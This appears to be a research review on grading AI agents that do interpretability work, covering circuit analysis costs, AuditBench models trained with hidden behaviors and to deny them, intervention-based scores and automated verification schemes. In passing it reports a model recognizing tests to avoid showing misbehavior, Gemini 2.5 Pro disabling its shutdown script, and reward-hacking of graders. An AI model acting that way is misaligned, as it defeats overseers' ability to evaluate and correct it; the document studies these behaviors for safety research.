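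A few accounts give a rough idea of how long hand analysis takes for small networks. A team found the docstring circuit during one cohort of a research training program, according to *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn describe analyzing two small networks that the researcher Stephen Casper had set as a challenge. They did this during a single hackathon, though Heimersheim added intervention and causal scrubbing tests to one of the analyses afterwards.

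The most precise figures are for attribution graphs, which each explain one prediction on one prompt. Lindsey and 26 coauthors report that a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours. Validation can take longer. Only about a quarter of their prompts gave satisfying insight, so if the failures took as long as the successes, each useful graph took four to eight hours before validation. This estimate excludes the work of building the tools, which included training a replacement network with 30 million features.

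Two later papers give similar figures. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) gives one to two hours of labor per graph, and *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) gives about two hours. Both cite publications led by Lindsey, so they don't independently confirm the earlier estimate.

Suppose analyzing a new circuit takes two people two weeks, or 160 hours in total. This is only a guess, but at that rate the 250 independent cases needed to measure an agent's accuracy to within five percentage points would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of one person's work. Checking 250 finished analyses would take 550 hours at 2.2 hours each, the average for experts in the study by Bai and colleagues.

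### Planting a behavior

Researchers can get a known answer without hand analysis by training a model to behave in a chosen way. In a 2025 audit at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective. They first trained it on invented documents about the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One of these biases was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to act on some of the biases and penalized it for mentioning them. The model also began to act more on the other biases, which suggests it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

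Four teams that didn't know the objective then tried to find it, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). But people who have learned the answer can't take the test again, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a benchmark that agents can repeat. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users, subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. For each behavior, they trained two models on example conversations and two on documents describing the behavior, and they also trained all four not to confess.

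The investigating agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with the model and use one additional tool. At the end it makes ten guesses, and the run counts as a success if any of them is right. In the most successful setups, another language model helps by writing many varied prompts:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues many raw texts | 58.0% |
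| Model writes the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| Model continues many answers that begin with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. Tools that look inside helped mainly on the easiest group of models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stricter of the two kinds of training against confession, they lowered the rate by about four points.

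In one of the models that were skeptical of AI regulation, the agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 of 16 when it could make the model continue many prepared answers. On another model, the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong clue that the model was cheating on coding tests. But the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of their tools.

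Success on AuditBench therefore certifies that an agent can find out what a model does. An agent can succeed without examining a single component.

### Why the behavior doesn't reveal the mechanism

Anthropic's hidden-objective model shows how much remains unknown after researchers plant a behavior. Lindsey and colleagues made attribution graphs of the model and found a feature that represents the reward-model biases. They were surprised to find it active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the topic. Without the conversation format, the same text activated the feature in only 1 of 100 cases. The training had apparently tied the biases to the model's role as an assistant.

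They also examined why the model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup. The bias features contributed only weakly. Features for ordinary recipe content, such as herbs, had stronger paths to "chocolate". The model seems to have learned a direct habit of recommending chocolate in addition to its broader hidden objective. An agent that attributed the answer entirely to that objective would agree with what the researchers had planted but miss the stronger paths. Someone would still have to do the hand analysis to grade the agent's explanation of the mechanism.

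Sometimes a network hasn't learned the function it was trained on. Casper trained his second challenge network on labels from a secret function and asked people to recover both the function and the mechanism. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked out how the network assigns its labels but argued that it had not learned the function. A grader who knew only the function would have marked a correct account of the network as wrong.

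Semi-synthetic models avoid this problem because their training constrains the internal steps as well as the output. The AuditBench models were trained without this constraint. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that such narrow training changes a small, easily readable part of a model's activity, which may make the planted behaviors too easy to find.

### Scores computed from interventions

Another substitute is a score computed from experiments on the network, without planted behaviors or human labels. Birardi and Paulo do this for attribution graphs of the language model Gemma-2-2B. Their program groups the features in a graph by how they respond to a few related prompts. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, with names such as "Texas" and "Say (Austin)". Human annotators had put 21 features into five groups.

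To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo ran the model on a prompt about a city in another state, suppressed that state's features and amplified the ones for Dallas, Texas and Austin. The swap succeeded if the model then answered "Austin". It succeeded for 40 of 49 states with the program's groups, 38 with the human groups and none with random features. People had annotated only the Dallas graph, so the program supplied the features to suppress for every other state in both conditions. The test therefore only partly compares people with the program.

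The method worked less consistently on other subjects. Swaps succeeded for 78 percent of pairs when the model had to name a book's author, 42 percent for a company's founder, and 19 percent for a painter's first name. With random features, the success rate never exceeded 8 percent. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried several combinations of groups and several strengths and counted the best result, so these rates reflect favorable conditions.

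A successful swap shows that a group of features can push the answer in the direction its label predicts, but the explanation may still be incomplete. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, Lindsey and colleagues found direct connections from Dallas to Austin alongside the route through Texas. Swapping the Texas features changes the answer even if an explanation omits these direct connections.

If researchers rewarded an agent for successful swaps, it could learn to amplify features like "Say (Austin)", which promote the answer directly. It would get the reward without finding out how the model gets from Dallas to Texas. MechRL's reward has a related gap, because it does not depend on what the components do.

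### Success on practical tasks

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind would judge interpretability by whether it helps people do something they need to do, and they give an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior on the company's existing tests because it had become much better at recognizing tests. Jack Lindsey's team used one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations related to recognizing tests. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved in roughly 8 percent of cases. Lindsey's team had a very incomplete understanding of how the model recognizes tests, but it was enough to repair the evaluation.

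Nanda's team came to this view partly through its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The researchers mostly measured how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations, and now think they would have learned faster from practical tests. For example, they had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They now try to get good evidence within two weeks of whether a research direction is working.

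Reading a model's written reasoning and changing its prompt sometimes makes interpretability unnecessary. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, researchers read its reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over its task, and the model always complied.

A practical result shows that a method works on the task tested, and it is hard to fake if the task is well chosen. But the 8 percent figure for Sonnet 4.5 would be the same whatever mechanism the model uses to recognize tests. Nanda's team also warns against optimizing too hard for any one task. A lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark but miss real deception.

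The team calls full reverse engineering "one bet among several" and does not want everyone to stop doing it. It holds projects on toy models, GPT-2 small and models with planted behaviors to a higher standard, because those models may have quirks that frontier models lack. But it lists teaching agents to do interpretability among the promising areas. Hand-analyzed circuits would meet the higher standard if agents trained or tested on them then did better work on current models.

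### The case for complete explanations

People who favor deeper analysis argue that practical tasks test only the ideas someone already has. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to choose each rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line. But when they traced how it completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", they found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. They expect that thinking of the right hypothesis will often be harder than testing it, especially as models become more complex.

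In the comments on the DeepMind post, one reader objects that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from more modest steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that a field can't pursue both understanding and a performance measure, because the measure takes over.

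Researchers also disagree about how complete an explanation has to be. In the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant offers the copy suppression head in GPT-2 small as the best example of a component explained on ordinary text. That explanation recovers 77 percent of the head's effect, but a more specific version recovers only 30 to 40 percent. A skeptic wants about 99 percent for large models. GPT-2 small already achieves most of GPT-4's improvement over a model whose components have been replaced by averages. An explanation could therefore account for 90 percent of that improvement and leave out everything that makes GPT-4 more capable, and possibly more dangerous, than GPT-2.

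The reply is that the differences that matter for safety may lie in a few specific places, and researchers could explain those without explaining the rest. Testing agents doesn't require the 99 percent standard, but the skeptic's argument is a reason not to treat a high test score as evidence that an agent could audit a whole model.

Casper thinks researchers have concentrated on problems that are too easy, often ones they picked because they expected to solve them. He explains in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that he set his two networks as a challenge to get one of the first clear successes on a problem that nobody had selected for being solvable. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's work impressed him, although they recovered the labeling function for only one of the networks. Their result shows that people can explain a network they didn't choose, but both networks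 were toy models.

Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* are an easy source of similar problems. Most months, the lab releases a small trained network and asks people to work out its algorithm. One network counts the distinct symbols in a list of ten. These puzzles don't address Casper's complaint about toy problems. A better response would be to have someone other than the analysts choose behaviors at random from a larger model, and to have the analysts report how many they failed to explain.

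### Verifying progress automatically

A 2025 post, *Prospects for Alignment Automation*, argues that agents could develop new interpretability methods without human reference answers. One agent would invent a method and apply it to a model, producing some reusable description of the model's internals. A separate agent would then use this description on tasks the inventor had never seen. The reward depends on two differences, averaged over the tasks:

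gain = performance with the method - performance without it

saving = computation without the method - computation with it

The initial analysis of the model doesn't count toward the computation, since many tasks can share it. Suppose the separate agent predicts which attacks will get past a model's safeguards. If the description raises the agent's accuracy from 70 to 80 percent and halves the computation, the method is rewarded for both improvements.

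Suitable tasks have answers that take a lot of work to predict by ordinary means but little work to check. One such task is predicting which of several training examples would most improve a model. Researchers can find the right answer once by brute force and reuse it to grade every method. The post estimates that about 25 such tasks would be enough for training and testing. It rules out tasks graded by a judge model, because methods would learn to exploit the judge's biases.

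This scheme certifies that a method makes a model's behavior easier to predict. The post gives a 5 percent chance that the scheme would lead to a full decompilation of a network, and 35 percent to a partial one that explains much of the network's performance. It gives 25 percent to task-specific tools that offer people little insight, and 15 percent to methods that win on every task without looking inside the model. These last two outcomes add up to a 40 percent chance of high rewards without much explanation. The remaining 20 percent covers other outcomes.

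According to the post, the resulting methods also probably wouldn't detect a model scheming toward a long-term goal, because the goal might extend far beyond the short inputs used in training. Hand-analyzed cases would still be useful here for checking whether a method that predicts well also describes the mechanism correctly.

### Agents draft, people check

Agents could write the first draft of an analysis rather than replace human analysis. Patel and colleagues had a small language model, GPT-5 mini, group and label the features in attribution graphs of Gemma-2-2B. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a denser one. GPT-5 mini found a group of features for the intermediate place in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas.

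They then annotated graphs for 1,000 completions of Wikipedia text, which would cost about $50 at 5 cents each. Reading the graphs by hand would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours. Another model picked ten for people to review, and the reviewers found two interesting. In one, Gemma-2-2B completes "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers are active although the text hasn't mentioned water, which suggests the model is already preparing to name a river.

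The drafts can look better than they are because their scores measure only whether a label helps another model recognize the texts and features that belong to a group. On 15 graphs that people had also annotated, the automatic labels scored as well as the human ones or slightly better. But on arithmetic, where researchers already knew much of the internal structure, Patel and colleagues found the automatic labels too coarse to capture it.

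The larger problem is that a checked draft is not an independent answer. Suppose an agent drafts 100 claims about components and gets 10 wrong. People correct some of the errors, and the result becomes the reference answer. If the same agent later takes the test and repeats its draft, its score depends on what the reviewers missed:

| Errors the reviewers caught | Score of the agent that wrote the draft | Score of an agent that makes no mistakes |
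|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 91 | 99 |
| 6 of 10 | 94 | 96 |
| 5 of 10 | 95 | 95 |
| 3 of 10 | 97 | 93 |

If an agent drafts the role explanations and reviewers catch fewer than half of its errors, that agent will score higher against the reviewed draft than an agent that makes no mistakes. Nobody seems to have measured how many errors people catch in such drafts. The nearest evidence is that human experts had found only 57 percent of the failures reported by Bai and colleagues' reviewing agent. Many of the rest concerned code rather than explanations, and some may have been false alarms, but 57 percent is uncomfortably close to half.

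Several precautions would restore some independence. Reviewers could choose their own experiments before reading the agent's conclusions. The drafts could come from a different model family than the agents under test, although models trained on the same papers may share mistakes. As with published labels, people should recheck a random sample. Birardi and Paulo make checking easier by grouping features with fixed rules, so a reviewer can trace each feature's group to a numerical threshold and change that threshold.

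People should also choose which behaviors to include. If a model picks the interesting cases, as it did for the Wikipedia graphs, the benchmark will favor mechanisms that models already recognize.

### When one more case is worth its cost

With 160 hours of work, people could analyze perhaps one new circuit from scratch or check about 70 drafts. Another circuit in GPT-2 small that copies a word to the output would rarely be worth analyzing from scratch, because agents can already draw on several like it. A new analysis is worth the most when it covers a kind of mechanism that existing cases don't, in a larger model, and the answer stays unpublished.

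One candidate comes from a math problem on which Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backward from the answer a user had suggested. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't explain why the model attends to the suggestion, because their graphs don't explain attention. If a large open-weight model does the same thing, outside researchers could analyze by hand why it attends to the suggestion. This would be a new kind of case, involving a behavior that people want to detect.

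Keeping a case unpublished helps prevent agents from memorizing the answer. Researchers can also reuse an unpublished case for longer with agents than with human teams, because they can restart an agent with no memory of its previous attempt. They would still have to keep the test prompts and answers out of later training data.

Keeping a result secret hurts researchers who need publications. They could publish the method at once and leave the result with an independent evaluator for a year or two. They could also publish half of their cases and keep the other half, as long as the two halves don't share a mechanism. Funders would probably have to pay for the unpublished half, since it would bring the researchers little credit until they released it.
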